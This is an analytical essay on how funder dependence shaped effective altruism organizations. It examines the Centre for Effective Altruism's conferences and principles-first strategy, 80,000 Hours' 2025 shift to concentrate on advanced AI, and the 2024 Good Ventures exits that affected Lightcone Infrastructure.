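The Centre's results for global health are harder to interpret. Attendees at its 2025 conferences made 151 pledges to give 10 percent of their income and 205 trial pledges. The Centre's progress report, *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), valued these at $2.6 million in additional donations, using an estimate by Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge. The Centre's operating costs in 2025 were $21.8 million. A funder interested only in donations would have found this a poor return, even if it credited the Centre with every pledge.

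But pledges are a by-product of conferences that people attend for other reasons. West told donors that 13 of the 64 best candidates for a 2022 program at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, had come through EA Global or EAGx. That made the conferences the program's second-largest source of top candidates. If even one or two of those 13 founded an excellent health charity, the calculation could change substantially.

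I think the reply explains most of the original gap in funding, but it doesn't answer one of the critics' points. A funder that wanted effective altruism as a whole to grow could pay for conferences open to every cause without first asking which cause gained the most from them. Open Philanthropy chose instead to have its two movement-building teams each ask what their own half would gain, and each team may have judged the Centre correctly by that standard.

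In *Going Bigger*, Coefficient Giving announced its global health program's 2026 call for proposals from careers and talent organizations. The outcome will further test the reply. If the Centre or a similar organization gets substantial money this way, the earlier gap will look more like a budget shortage than a settled view about what recruitment is worth.

### Conferences

The Centre's preference among causes is clearest at its conferences. In 2023, a third of the main-stage content at EA Global dealt with questions common to all causes, such as how to compare them. According to Robinson, 64 percent of the remaining content concerned existential risk, 21 percent global health and development, and 15 percent animal welfare. Existential risk therefore made up about 43 percent of all main-stage content, global health 14 percent, and animal welfare 10 percent.

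The Centre then limited its February 2024 conference in the San Francisco Bay Area to catastrophic risks. The first reason its events team gave was that most of the Centre's money came from funders who prioritized catastrophic risks and were "more excited" about trying events of this kind. The team added that most of its own members also leaned toward catastrophic risks, and that earlier Bay Area conferences had drawn people interested mainly in AI safety. People from other causes had found those events less useful, and with a clear label they would know the focus in advance.

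The team also said that money from catastrophic-risk funders allowed the Centre to maintain programs for every cause, a point critics tended to overlook. Funders who hoped EA Global in London would produce AI and biosecurity researchers were, in effect, also paying for animal advocates to attend.

The announcement upset some readers. The head of another community-building organization called it corrosive to the goal of a "big tent" movement. Others objected less to the event than to the prospect of a year without a general EA Global in the Americas, though the Centre did hold one in Boston later in 2024. One animal advocate, however, wanted more specialized events. This person mostly talked to other animal advocates at EA Global and thought that conversations with everyone else rarely led anywhere.

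According to *Review of EA Global: Bay Area 2024*, 37 percent of survey respondents rated the experiment more valuable than a standard EA Global and 9 percent rated it less valuable, though these ratings come only from people who chose to attend a conference about catastrophic risks. About 90 percent thought they would more likely than not have come without the theme, so it did little to bring in new people.

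The Centre did not need to guess its funder's wishes, because the funder had already made its priorities clear, and the events team had other sensible reasons for holding the catastrophic-risk conference. The timing does raise some suspicion that the Centre was anticipating those wishes. When West wrote his appeal, the Centre had enough money to last until June 2024. It held the conference that February, Open Philanthropy made its next large grant in May, and the Bay Area conference of 2025 had no theme. The team had also looked into a conference on global health and, more briefly, one on farm animals, but the catastrophic-risk conference was the one it could readily pay for, which again looks like selection.

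### Principles first

While the Centre was looking for a permanent chief executive, its board was open to other strategies, and Robinson later acknowledged that it might have changed direction. He took over in February 2024 and that August committed the Centre to a "principles-first" approach. The Centre would promote general habits of thought, such as caring about how many people an action helps and being willing to change one's mind, ahead of any particular cause. It repeated the decision in its strategy for 2025 and 2026, where it explicitly rejected "becoming an AI org."

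The Centre considered its direction when one catastrophic-risk program supplied most of its income, and it kept its general mission. Dependence on a specialized funder therefore doesn't automatically make an organization pivot to AI. But the funder had never clearly wanted the Centre to do anything else. The capacity-building program valued broad organizations as places to find people for AI and biosecurity, so we can't infer from the Centre's choice what would have happened if the two had disagreed.

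Robinson wrote that when the Centre does favor some causes over others, AI safety gets the most attention. He expected that to continue because of the opinions of staff, the funder and the views of experts. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend the capacity-building program's money on a conference purely about animal welfare, because the donor hadn't intended that. The Centre also had to do well on the measures its funders cared about to get more money from them. He was interested in running more events on animals and global health, but expected this to be difficult because other funders were reluctant to pay for community building.

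His admission about measures is as close to a plain statement of anticipation as a chief executive is likely to publish. He had no obvious need to make it, and it weakened his claim that principles came first.

The staff would probably have leaned at least somewhat the same way with a different funder. In an informal survey in 2023, they picked existential risk most often as a priority, followed by existential risk from AI specifically. It is hard to say how much of this the funder caused, because the survey came after years of hiring with its money. The same difficulty applies to Robinson, who had managed grant programs in global health and farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy. At first he regarded AI safety as a delusion of privileged people in the technology industry, but he changed his mind after many hours of conversation with people whose values he shared. His colleagues' arguments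 may have been good, but he heard them while working for the funder, so shared staff and deference could explain his change of view at least as well as an independent response to AI progress.

Open Philanthropy's staff also had a chance to comment on the commitment to principles before Robinson published it. He thanked Eli Rose from the capacity-building program and James Snowden from its global health counterpart, among others, for helping him refine the post. Consulting funders isn't improper, and Robinson consulted both programs, but their involvement means the post can't serve as an example of the Centre setting its course without its funders.

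Since then the Centre has added some work on AI but expanded its general programs faster, which an organization turning into an AI charity would not normally do. Effective Ventures reported that in the year to June 2025 the Centre set up one special events team for AI and another for movement building. In the same year it held its largest EA Global so far, with 1,596 people in London, and launched introductory events called "EA Summits". During 2025 it increased the number of these summits from three to nine, and its staff grew from 42 to 66, though many of the new staff worked in operations and some came from projects that the Centre absorbed.

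### The search for other donors

The Centre has said for years that it wants a wider range of donors. In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, it called a single dominant funder a huge risk to the movement. It also admitted that organizations, itself included, had never learned to raise money because they could always go to Open Philanthropy or FTX. It planned to diversify both its own income and the movement's.

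The Centre's main step so far has been to merge with EA Funds in July 2025, which gave it a way to raise money for other people's projects. According to *Building sustainable momentum*, in 2026 it wanted to hire a director of partnerships and more fundraisers, but much of their work would be raising money for EA Funds rather than for the Centre's own costs. If that works, the movement will have more sources of money, but the Centre may still depend on the same funder for its salaries.

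It is also unclear whether small increases in funding diversity help. One reader of West's appeal calculated that Open Philanthropy would supply between 80 and 92 percent of the Centre's 2024 budget, depending on how much of a $3.6 million gap other donors filled. He thought it futile to donate for the sake of diversity within that range, and that most of the benefit would come as the share fell toward 50 percent, where the Centre could conceivably carry on without its main funder. Another reader argued that a donor who wanted less emphasis on catastrophic risks could do more by funding other organizations, since $3.6 million would cover the entire annual budgets of Charity Entrepreneurship and Probably Good, a career-advice organization, plus half that of Giving What We Can. West largely agreed, and said that people should give because they wanted the specific projects the money would buy,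 such as a paid organizer in Boston.

### A hypothetical renewal

A calculation with hypothetical numbers, not the Centre's actual finances, shows why an organization that depends on one funder may find it hard to broaden.

An organization has a budget of $10 million, with $8 million from its largest funder and $2 million from everyone else. Its director thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the largest funder will renew. A broader strategy would appeal to more donors and raise other income to $3 million, but she thinks it would cut the chance of renewal to 80 percent. Expected income is the largest funder's grant multiplied by its chance of renewal, plus the other income.

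| Largest grant | Strategy | Chance of renewal | Other income | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | Current | 95% | $2 million | $9.6 million |
| $8 million | Broader | 80% | $3 million | $9.4 million |
| $4 million | Current | 95% | $6 million | $9.8 million |
| $4 million | Broader | 80% | $9 million | $12.2 million |

With an $8 million grant, the broader strategy lowers her expected income by $200,000. If the largest grant were only $4 million, the same strategy, with the same 50 percent increase in other income, would raise it by $2.4 million. The director's values and the funder's behavior are the same in both cases, but with the larger grant she has more to lose and a smaller base of other donors to build on.

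Under these assumptions, broadening leaves an organization better off only if its largest funder supplies less than about 77 percent of the budget. That threshold is rough, because small changes in the guesses behind it can reverse the answer for an organization near an 80 percent share. If the broader strategy cut the chance of renewal to 85 percent instead of 80, the threshold would rise to about 83 percent, and the organization with the $8 million grant would do slightly better by broadening.

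The model leaves out a good deal. Funders often reduce a grant instead of ending it. West, for instance, was about 80 percent confident that the Centre's support would stay roughly the same. Expected income also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. For the organization with the $8 million grant, the broader strategy raises the chance of losing four-fifths of its budget from one in twenty to one in five, which might frighten a director even if the average were favorable. Over several years the comparison could reverse, because new donors may give again and bring in others, although recruiting them costs money. A funder that pays only its "fair share" may reduce its grant as other donors give more, or it may welcome their support and leave its grant unchanged.

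An organization's income doesn't measure how much good it does, so a director may accept a financial loss to pursue what she believes matters most, whether that means narrowing the organization's focus to AI or keeping it broad.

The drop in the chance of renewal is also only the director's guess. After Robinson publicly recommitted the Centre to its general mission in August 2024, the funder did not pull back. In October, Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF UK, May 2024)* put that year's main grant at just under $9 million. The funder's later list gives $23.2 million for what appears to be the same grant.

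## 80,000 Hours: the 2025 decision to concentrate on advanced AI

80,000 Hours is named for the rough number of hours in a career. For years its free advice covered pandemics, nuclear war, factory farming and global health as well as AI. In March 2025 it decided to put its new effort into AI, seven months after the Centre for Effective Altruism had committed to staying general. The same Open Philanthropy program was the largest funder of both organizations.

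The organization is large by the movement's standards. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that in 2024 it spent $10.4 million, had 6.6 million website visits, held about 1,300 advising calls and listed about 5,500 jobs. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59 percent said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, more than named any other influence.

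### What changed and what stayed

In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours said it would concentrate on helping people "work on safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Its staff mostly use a definition from Google DeepMind, under which an AI counts as AGI if it does at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

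80,000 Hours expected to stop publishing new articles on topics unrelated to AGI, do little or no research into careers in other areas, and do less to build the effective altruism movement. Its existing articles and podcast episodes would stay online, though those on other causes might be harder to find. Staff would judge new work by how much it helped AI go well, so an article on engineered pandemics could still qualify if AI made them more likely.

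Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, gave more detail two weeks later. The table summarizes his plans for each program.

| Program | Before | Plan from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Many causes | New work only where it bears on AI |
| Podcast | About 40% of recent episodes on AI | About 80% on AI |
| Job board | Staff looked for roles in many causes | Fewer global health, climate and animal roles, found more automatically |
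| Advising | Already favored people interested in AI and other top problems | Little change, with a higher bar for people not mainly interested in AI |
| Headhunting | Already focused on AI | No change |

The podcast and the website needed to change the most. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, said that only about 12 of the 38 main-feed episodes in 2024 had been about AI. The programs that worked with people individually had shifted toward AI before 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy.

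### The stated reasons

80,000 Hours first argued that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Its evidence included forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Staff member Cody Fenwick said that the site's AGI forecast had been around 2056 to 2058 in March 2022 and had since moved to 2030.

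David Mathers, a reader, objected that an AI could meet the Metaculus criteria by doing well on a few tests and assembling a model car, which is much less than being able to replace any office worker. Bowerman agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" for AGI, and said he had included it to show how much expectations had moved. That shift also matters for judging the funder's influence, because a change of more than 25 years in a public forecast gave both the funder and the organization a specific, datable reason to reconsider strategy.

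The second reason was that governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people had a limited time to influence them.

The third reason was limited capacity. 80,000 Hours didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that before anything else. Arden Koehler, who leads the website team, thought the site did not reflect how soon AGI might come or how many kinds of risk it might bring. Limited capacity explains why 80,000 Hours treated its programs differently, since writing an article about malaria takes time away from writing one about AI, while listing a malaria job takes little time.

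80,000 Hours did not have to change its view of what was most important to do this. It had ranked AI risk first since 2016, and many of its staff already agreed. The ranking alone does not explain why the organization waited nine years to act on it so fully.

### How much of the money came from Open Philanthropy

80,000 Hours publishes its income but not the share of it that comes from its largest donor. Comparing Open Philanthropy's list of grants with the yearly totals in 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* (2025) gives a reasonable estimate.

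| Years | Open Philanthropy grants | Total income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | $1.6 million | $3.7 million | 45% |
| 2019–2021 | $8.3 million | $13.6 million | 61% |
| 2022–2024 | $26.8 million | $35.3 million | 76% |
| All years | $36.7 million | $52.5 million | 70% |

The same method gives 89 percent for 2023 and 52 percent for 2024, but shares for single years are less reliable because a grant awarded in one autumn may reach the accounts the next year. Coefficient Giving was clearly the largest donor, and nobody else on the donor list could have taken over. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, it had given more than £20 million by January 2026, and the next largest donor had given between £1 million and £2 million.

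Open Philanthropy was more cautious at first. It planned to cap its second grant at the lowest of three amounts, including the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors during 2017 (Open Philanthropy, 2017). That turned out to be the lowest, so the 2018 grant was only $510,000, as Open Philanthropy explained at the time. In 2019 it gave 80,000 Hours $4.8 million, about twice what all other donors gave that year.

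80,000 Hours depended on its main funder but wasn't short of cash. By the end of 2024, its income since 2012 had exceeded its spending by nearly $16 million, or about 18 months of its 2025 budget. It said in its review that it was "not currently fundraising". This makes it less likely that fear of an imminent funding refusal drove the decision. Still, 18 months is not very long for an organization with dozens of salaries to pay and no second large donor.

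80,000 Hours also planned to cut marketing that its funder had just paid for. In February 2025, Good Ventures awarded $2.7 million to expand the audience for the organization's website, newsletter and advice, according to the foundation's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)*. A few months later, 80,000 Hours concluded that its advertisements weren't attracting enough promising users for the money, and planned to reduce its marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. The funder may have agreed to this in advance, but an organization mainly concerned with pleasing its funder would probably have been slower to criticize the advertising.

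### What it believed before the money

Open Philanthropy's staff recorded their forecasts for the first grant on December 16, 2016, and 80,000 Hours lists 2017 as the first year it received money from them. The ranking of AI therefore came before the first grant, and about three years before the first multimillion-dollar one, so it can't have begun as a condition of a grant.

However, the gap at the beginning may have been only months, and the two organizations already had ties. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, had followed 80,000 Hours for several years. Open Philanthropy was already interested in AI in 2016, and its reasoning may have influenced the staff of 80,000 Hours, or both may have listened to the same people.

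AI was not a condition of the first grant. Beckstead's team mainly asked how many people had changed their career plans because of 80,000 Hours. It counted about 1,500 changes since 2011, weighted so that one unit was worth about as much as a Giving What We Can pledge. For the renewal, the team planned to ask about hiring, fundraising, further career changes, marketing and the quality of the writing. Its main reservation was that some of the organization's documents seemed "salesy" and claimed too much credit.

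By 2023 Open Philanthropy's purpose was narrower. That October it recommended $2.4 million for marketing as part of its work to build a community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks, though the service being advertised still covered many causes.

Open Philanthropy's influence looks more like selection of an organization that already favored AI than a direct request to change. Between the start of 2023 and February 2025, its catastrophic-risk side awarded 80,000 Hours about $25 million. Its global health side spent far less on careers, work that Open Philanthropy described as in its early stages. 80,000 Hours, which already ranked AI first, increased its spending from $1.2 million in 2018 to $10.4 million in 2024. One commenter called the other careers organizations "minnows" by comparison. If Open Philanthropy had divided its money differently, the 2025 decision would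 have removed a much smaller share of the career advice available for other causes.

### What the staff said about the funder

When 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the announcement on the EA Forum, at least seven of its staff answered comments, some at length. None mentioned Open Philanthropy or said whether any funder had encouraged, opposed or known about the change. The comment closest to the subject came from Jason, who could accept the new direction if it was what the organization's "staff, leadership, and donors want". The staff did not respond to the remark about donors, and no one asked them to.

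This silence is only weak evidence that the funder's role was small. Staff who had never discussed the matter with a funder would have had no reason to bring it up, but staff who had discussed it might also have said nothing, because they thought it private or too obvious to mention. The silence is still slight evidence because people in the movement do sometimes volunteer such information, as the Centre's events team did when it explained its conference on catastrophic risks.

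Open Philanthropy probably knew the change was coming. It recommended $6.6 million in general support for 80,000 Hours in October 2024, five months before the announcement. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours and took no part in the decision, said the organization had been discussing the change for more than a year. If so, the discussion was already under way when Open Philanthropy investigated the grant, and it would be odd if nobody had mentioned it.

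The funder also had a connection to 80,000 Hours through the board of Effective Ventures, which 80,000 Hours belonged to until April 1, 2025. Eli Rose, of the funder's capacity-building program, became a trustee of Effective Ventures in February 2024, and so had a formal role in overseeing 80,000 Hours while it was deciding on its strategy. There is no public evidence that Rose influenced the strategy, and trustees often withdraw from decisions in which they have another interest.

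### Timing and comparable organizations

If Messinger was right, serious discussion began by early 2024, some months before Open Philanthropy published its separate call for AI projects. That was well after the funder put recruiting for AI safety at the top of its wish list in 2022, and more than a year after ChatGPT's release. The dates are therefore consistent with 80,000 Hours anticipating what its funder wanted, and also with both organizations responding to the same advances in AI.

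A change of leadership may also explain some of the nine-year delay. After the collapse of FTX, 80,000 Hours spent more than a year with an interim chief executive, which made ambitious plans difficult. Bowerman took over in January 2024, and the organization says the stability that followed allowed it to develop its strategic focus.

80,000 Hours announced the decision after two grants rather than shortly before a renewal. It didn't need to announce anything to get that money, though its private plans may have helped. One critic of the decision, who works on AI full-time, also pointed out that 80,000 Hours had recently given factory farming and war between great powers more prominence in its list of problems. An organization that depended so heavily on a funder interested in AI, and was trying to anticipate that funder's wishes, would have had little reason to promote factory farming.

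Comparisons with other organizations are weak evidence of how far the funder influenced the decision. Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, described Probably Good as leaning toward global health and Animal Advocacy Careers as focused on animals. Neither followed 80,000 Hours into AI, but that was to be expected because they serve people with other priorities. There is no obvious careers organization of similar size and breadth with a different main funder. The Centre is the closest comparison, and its choice suggests that the capacity-building program was willing to fund either strategy.

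### Could a separate brand have kept the general service?

The comment with the most votes came from a user called Rockwell, who was fairly convinced by the new direction but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it under another name. The original organization had spent 13 years building its advice, its search rankings and people's trust. Smaller projects could not replace these quickly, and people who weren't yet interested in AI might never arrive.

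Fenwick replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that the harder question was what to do with its existing staff and audience. Fenwick also said the existing site didn't convey how urgent the staff thought AI was. Koehler added that a new organization would take time to set up and find readers. She also thought an organization that chooses causes by importance should tell its audience which one it considers most pressing.

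Another commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours could hand its other work to someone else. Fenwick answered that the new strategy continued a direction the organization had followed for years, so no part of the organization had a separate focus that could be split off. That answer is true of headhunting and mostly true of advising, but it is less convincing for the podcast, because about two-thirds of the previous year's episodes were not about AI.

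Jakob Lohmar objected that someone should give career advice across all causes, and that 80,000 Hours should do it because it was best placed to. Jason replied that the same argument works for AI, since someone should give excellent advice on AI careers immediately and 80,000 Hours was best placed to do that too. If both are right, the right choice depends on which gap another organization could fill sooner.

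Whether anyone replaces 80,000 Hours' general career service also depends on who would pay for it. A general service with even half of 80,000 Hours' budget would have cost about $5 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy's global health program had ever spent on careers in total. The capacity-building program could have paid, but it had less reason to. The funder's priorities may have had more effect on whether a replacement could get funding than on 80,000 Hours' decision. Even if 80,000 Hours chose AI for its own reasons, there would still be no donor ready to keep the old service going without it.

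### Consultation and notice

In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI* (2025), a student writing as BiologyTranslated accepted that the decision might be right but objected to the lack of warning. 80,000 Hours' coaching had helped the student move from clinical medicine to biosecurity. The student argued that a few months' notice would have given organizations such as Probably Good time to prepare, and student groups time to find other places to send new members.

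Noah Birnbaum, an organizer of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, said that the group asked everyone who finished its introductory course to apply for 80,000 Hours' advice. The organizers were already uncomfortable with how far that advice leaned toward AI, and now expected to stop asking.

One person who replied to BiologyTranslated thought the decision only made official what had long been true, and preferred the "blatant" honesty of the announcement. Another doubted that advance notice would have done much beyond softening the shock. BiologyTranslated was partly persuaded, but still wanted large organizations to announce planned changes of direction beforehand.

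The staff defended the decision and apologized for how they had presented it. Bowerman said he wished he had done more to reduce the hurt it caused, and Koehler said she should have helped make clear in the post how much thought had gone into the downsides. They suggested that student groups offer members several sources of advice. They also said they hoped that publishing the strategy would let other organizations see the gaps and plan around them. This answers the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about too little notice, since other organizations learned of the gaps only as they opened.

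### Could the decision be reversed?

A commenter called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit to returning to many causes if AI progressed slowly, because an emergency measure might otherwise become permanent. For example, 80,000 Hours could promise to broaden again if investment in AI fell below a certain amount, or if AI models had not passed a chosen test by 2030.

80,000 Hours said in the announcement that it would identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it named no thresholds. It also said it would need fairly strong reasons to change course. Hiring for AI may make it harder for the organization to return to other subjects later, because the staff who would have to propose the change will mostly have joined to work on AI.

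80,000 Hours has since moved its forecast slightly later. In early 2026 it replaced "AGI by 2030" on its website with "within the next decade", and explained that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept the same strategy, which is reasonable because it would still consider AI urgent with five more years, though a commitment tied strictly to 2030 would have become harder to justify.

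### What the two explanations predict

If the funder drove the decision, we would expect 80,000 Hours to have come to favor AI after the money arrived, and to stay focused on AI for as long as the funder does. If its own judgment drove the decision, we would expect it to have favored AI before the money arrived, and to broaden its focus again if AGI starts to look distant.

| Question | Funder-driven | Judgment-driven | What happened |
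|---|---|---|---|
| When did it rank AI first? | After the large grants | Before them | Before any grant |
| When did it narrow its work? | When the funder saw less need for broad recruiting | When staff expected AGI sooner | When both were happening |
| What did it keep? | Whatever the funder valued | Whatever took little time from AI work | Old articles and some jobs in every cause |
| What if AGI looks further off? | No change unless the funder changes | A broader strategy | A small delay so far, and no change |

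The first row clearly distinguishes between the explanations, but only for where the belief came from, not for why the organization dropped other work. The second row can't distinguish between them, because the funder's reason for supporting broad recruiting was weakening in the same years that forecasters came to expect AGI sooner. The third row somewhat favors the judgment explanation, because the capacity-building program gains almost nothing from a listing for a malaria job. The last row can't be assessed until there is a larger change in the forecasts or a year in which the funder and the organization disagree about AI.

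Private documents could provide more evidence. Bowerman's announcement came from a longer strategy document, and Open Philanthropy must have had some account of the organization's plans when it renewed its support in 2024. If the funder's staff commented on a draft, their comments would show whether they were pushing for the change or only learning of it.

Judging by the public evidence, 80,000 Hours would probably have concentrated on AI even if its funder had been equally generous but had no view on causes. It had ranked AI highly for years, its staff largely agreed with that ranking, and the reasons they gave for the decision were specific and consistent with its timing. The funder's influence is clearer in how large this particular organization had become by 2025, and in how little money was available to anyone who wanted to replace the work it gave up.

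### The strategy in 2026

In *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours*, published in May, 80,000 Hours (2026) says it focuses on "existential-scale issues stemming from the creation of advanced AI". Its examples are AI systems that seek power, people who use AI to seize extreme power, and biological threats that AI makes worse. It still calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would work on something else if it stopped believing AI was the most pressing problem. It considers itself part of the effective altruism ecosystem but aims to act on its own views. The document refers to AI that could do most economically valuable mental work "likely by 2040", a cautious date chosen so that the page would not need frequent revision.

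80,000 Hours has grown quickly since the decision. Its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports 50 staff, up from about 31 in 2024, and two newly hired podcast hosts. Its new video program makes films about AI risk, and the first had more than five million views by September 2025. In a May 2026 hiring notice, the organization advertised eight more positions and called staff capacity one of its biggest bottlenecks.

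The career guide is the main general product the organization kept. 80,000 Hours planned to publish the new edition in late May 2026 with two added chapters on AI, including one arguing that AI is the most pressing issue facing society.

Total donations to 80,000 Hours rose from about £30.9 million by May 2024 to about £45 million by January 2026, so nearly a third of all the money it had raised arrived in those 20 months. Coefficient Giving donated in both 2025 and 2026.

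## The 2024 Good Ventures exits and the grantees they affected

The exits that Good Ventures announced in June 2024 show what happens to a grantee whose work its funder no longer wants. The case of 80,000 Hours can't show this, because it moved toward its largest funder's main interest when it chose AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, which works mainly on AI risk, was one of the grantees that Good Ventures shut out.

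### The announcement

Good Ventures said it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not take on new causes in the near term. It expected to keep increasing its giving in the areas it already funded. The exits made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area, and no program would close entirely. Good Ventures had already told the grantees who were immediately affected. It apologized to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

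The foundation had been adding focus areas quickly as it tried to reach a "spend-down" rate of giving, one that would eventually use up its money. It said it had underestimated how much time its leaders would need for each new cause, and that the expansion had "stretched us too thin."

Good Ventures made the decision, but Berger apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it better. He said staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might take up much of the donors' attention.

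Less than 5 percent of Good Ventures' giving can still be a large sum. At its 2025 level of roughly $800 million, 5 percent would be $40 million, about four times the original annual budget of the program for effective giving and careers. An exit within the limit of 10 percent per focus area can also remove most of a small field's funding. Suppose a farm animal program spends $100 million a year, including $5 million on shrimp and insects, and all other donors together give $1 million for those animals. Ending that work would affect only 5 percent of the program's spending but remove five-sixths of the field's money.

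### Which areas lost support

Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the exits. Berger gave one example, research on whether digital minds (minds that run on computers, such as future AI systems) could matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the subject as a possible new focus area, but Good Ventures was not planning to fund it, so this wasn't strictly an exit. Grantees and other readers pieced together the rest of the list in the online discussion that followed.

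| Area | Who identified it | What the funder's side said |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger | Named in June 2024 as work Good Ventures would not fund |
| Insects, shrimp and other invertebrates | Commenters | Moskovitz used insects as an example of work that had not convinced him |
| Wild animals | Commenters | Not named by Good Ventures or by Berger |
| Gene editing | One commenter, who was unsure how far the exit went | Not named by Good Ventures or by Berger |
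| Building the rationalist community | Oliver Habryka of Lightcone | Eli Rose of the capacity-building program later confirmed that Good Ventures had left "this broad space" |

At the time, the exit from digital minds was the only one officially confirmed. The evidence for the exits from invertebrates and the rationalist community is nearly as good, because it comes from the donor himself and the grantmaker responsible. The evidence for exits from wild animals and gene editing is weaker, although the exits did cost Rethink Priorities some of its funding for research on animals.

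Good Ventures wanted other donors to take on some of the work it was leaving, but without a list of that work, small donors couldn't easily find the gaps to fill. Several readers asked for the list for this reason. Moskovitz answered that more detail would give people more to attack, and that he would rather be "less legible." He was thinking mainly of effective altruists who wanted to argue about exactly where the boundaries lay.

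### Moskovitz's reasons

Answering questions in the discussion, Moskovitz said Good Ventures had come to treat its money as nearly unlimited and had wrongly assumed the same of everything else that grantmaking requires, including energy, attention and political influence. He said he spent some energy on almost every area he funded, and found this harder to justify when he lacked conviction about the work.

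He was not convinced, for example, that a dollar spent on insects was better than a dollar spent on chickens, cows or pigs. He thought he could be persuaded, but after considering the question for a long time, he hadn't been. Insect work didn't cost much, but the number of small areas like it kept growing, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about insects take the lead. He was more willing to accept the anxiety of funding national political work, where he feared retaliation, because he believed in that work.

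Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did with his money. He had once proposed endowing an independent organization that would make its own grants, so that Good Ventures could say it did not control the decisions. His team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept this, and he came to agree. He said people in San Francisco still blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he had not voted for Boudin. Good Ventures had made a grant in 2019 for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin, and a public statement explaining this had barely helped.

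Good Ventures had first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant. Moskovitz said this failed because he couldn't reliably predict, when a grant was made, whether he would later regret it. He had disagreed with the results too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment by default, so he cut whole categories where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble. He had gone along with his advisers for "a really long time" before it became too much. Good Ventures pays for a very high share of the grants recommended to it, but this doesn't show that its donors are happy with all of them.

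AI played a part in the decision, since defending research on insects took time that Moskovitz could have spent on AI. He said that AI safety deserved more of his non-financial resources, at least for the time being, and that he already felt "more than fully occupied" with it.

Many readers summed this up as a concern for public relations, but Moskovitz said that reducing his reasons to "PR risk" was too narrow. Habryka had suggested that the donors had strong opinions about work that might hurt their reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might impose other costs on them. Moskovitz at first called this basically right, and added that research on digital minds encouraged people to think that worries about AI depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He then took the remark back because he thought readers had missed that he was also agreeing about costs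 other than reputation. He said he had not meant to argue against research on digital minds, that he thought such minds deserved moral concern, and that he hoped another donor would fund the work. He also asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing.

Moskovitz was clearly concerned about reputation, but that doesn't explain the choice of areas very well. One commenter noted that most of the movement's bad press in the previous year had been about FTX and AI risk, while the abandoned areas had attracted little. A donor who cared only about bad press would have had more reason to stop funding AI risk work than shrimp welfare. Moskovitz replied that he still expected plenty of criticism but wanted less of it. His explanation about conviction fits better, since he was apparently willing to take criticism only for work he believed in.

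### Did money move from animals to AI?

The budget for farm animal welfare was not changing, and any money released by an exit within that program would go to other work for farm animals. One participant pointed this out to a reader who had understood the exits as a plan to defund animal work to pay for AI. Good Ventures was also leaving, or declining to enter, some AI-related areas.

The exits therefore moved money between kinds of animal work. This was still a loss for people who thought Good Ventures had dropped the best kind. One advocate argued that some of the most cost-effective projects, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, could get funding only because effective altruists had been willing to explore strange ideas. Other animal groups were already campaigning for chickens and developing alternatives to meat before the movement's money arrived, so if the advocate was right, Good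 Ventures kept funding the animal work that needed effective altruists least.

### Lightcone Infrastructure and the limits of working on AI

Lightcone runs LessWrong, an online forum that is the main meeting place of the rationalist community, whose members try to improve their reasoning and began discussing the dangers of advanced AI long before most people did. It also runs the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California. In 2025 Lightcone designed the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that has had more than nine million views.

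Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, lost Good Ventures' funding even though it worked on AI and Open Philanthropy's own evidence about it was favorable. According to Lightcone, Open Philanthropy used its 2020 survey to estimate how much several grantees spent per unit of impact on people's careers and work. The estimates were $46 for LessWrong, $88 for 80,000 Hours, and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum.

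These figures are rough. Open Philanthropy chose the organizations partly by how easily it could find their budgets, and it treated the estimates as only one input into its decisions. Rose, who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, also warned that the surveys were poor at detecting harm. He thought extra money for LessWrong would probably achieve much less than the average dollar had, because users write most of the site's content. Still, he believed LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety, and that people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best options for a donation.

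Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw from part of Lightcone's work the year before the announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and early work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else. Habryka, who leads Lightcone, said Open Philanthropy had turned down the other projects after six months of delay, without asking how much money they needed.

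Good Ventures' decision then ruled out funding for LessWrong as well. Rose wrote that it came before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew its support or how much to give, and that he wasn't sure what the answer would have been. The exit removed the chance for Open Philanthropy's staff to renew that support, but Lightcone might have lost some or all of the money anyway.

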